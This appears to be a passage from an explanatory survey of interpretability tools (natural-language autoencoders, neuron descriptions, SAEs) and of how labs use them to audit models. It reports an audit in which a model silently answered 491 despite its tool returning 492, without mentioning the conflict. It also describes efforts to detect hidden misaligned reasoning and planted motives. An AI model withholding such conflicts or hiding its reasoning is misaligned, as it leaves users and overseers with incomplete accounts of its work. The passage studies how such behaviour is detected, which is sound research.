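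The main weakness of NLAs is that they make things up. Some of their claims about the input are clearly false, and the rate of false claims didn't fall during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the input, not claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. In the planted-motive test, it started as a copy of the model under audit, so it may already have contained information about the fictional study.

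Interventions provide some support for an NLA's explanations. In the rhyme example, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words in the NLA's text, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each explanation is about 500 tokens long. An auditor could run an NLA on a few tokens of the lease, treat recurring themes as hypotheses, and test them by changing the lease.

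### Reading neurons directly

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in November 2026 that researchers may not need a second model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the ablation damage that such a replacement could repair.

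*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a companion essay by Cammarata, disputes that superposition explains why neurons look polysemantic. Cammarata retrained an old image model with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and almost every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

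If this is right, several checks become unnecessary. Neurons are part of the model, so they have no reconstruction error and don't depend on an SAE's random seed. But ignoring weak activations introduces a different error, which anyone using this shortcut should measure on the text they are studying. The 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, so it doesn't show whether a description distinguishes a contract from a statute.

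*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so results on ordinary text may not cover the cases that safety researchers worry about. It suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. It also raises the question of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The reply reports no experiments, so it identifies a gap in Goodfire's evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions fail. The same tests would be just as useful for SAEs.

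### SAEs in laboratories' model assessments

In Anthropic's published examples from 2026, SAEs serve mainly to check findings from other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the effects of SAE latents on the output and found that latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call. These influenced the final answer more than the latents for the tool's result did.

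Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. By December 2026 the team was concentrating on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. An incomplete explanation can be enough for these purposes if it leads to something researchers can confirm independently, such as the faulty translations behind the Russian answers.
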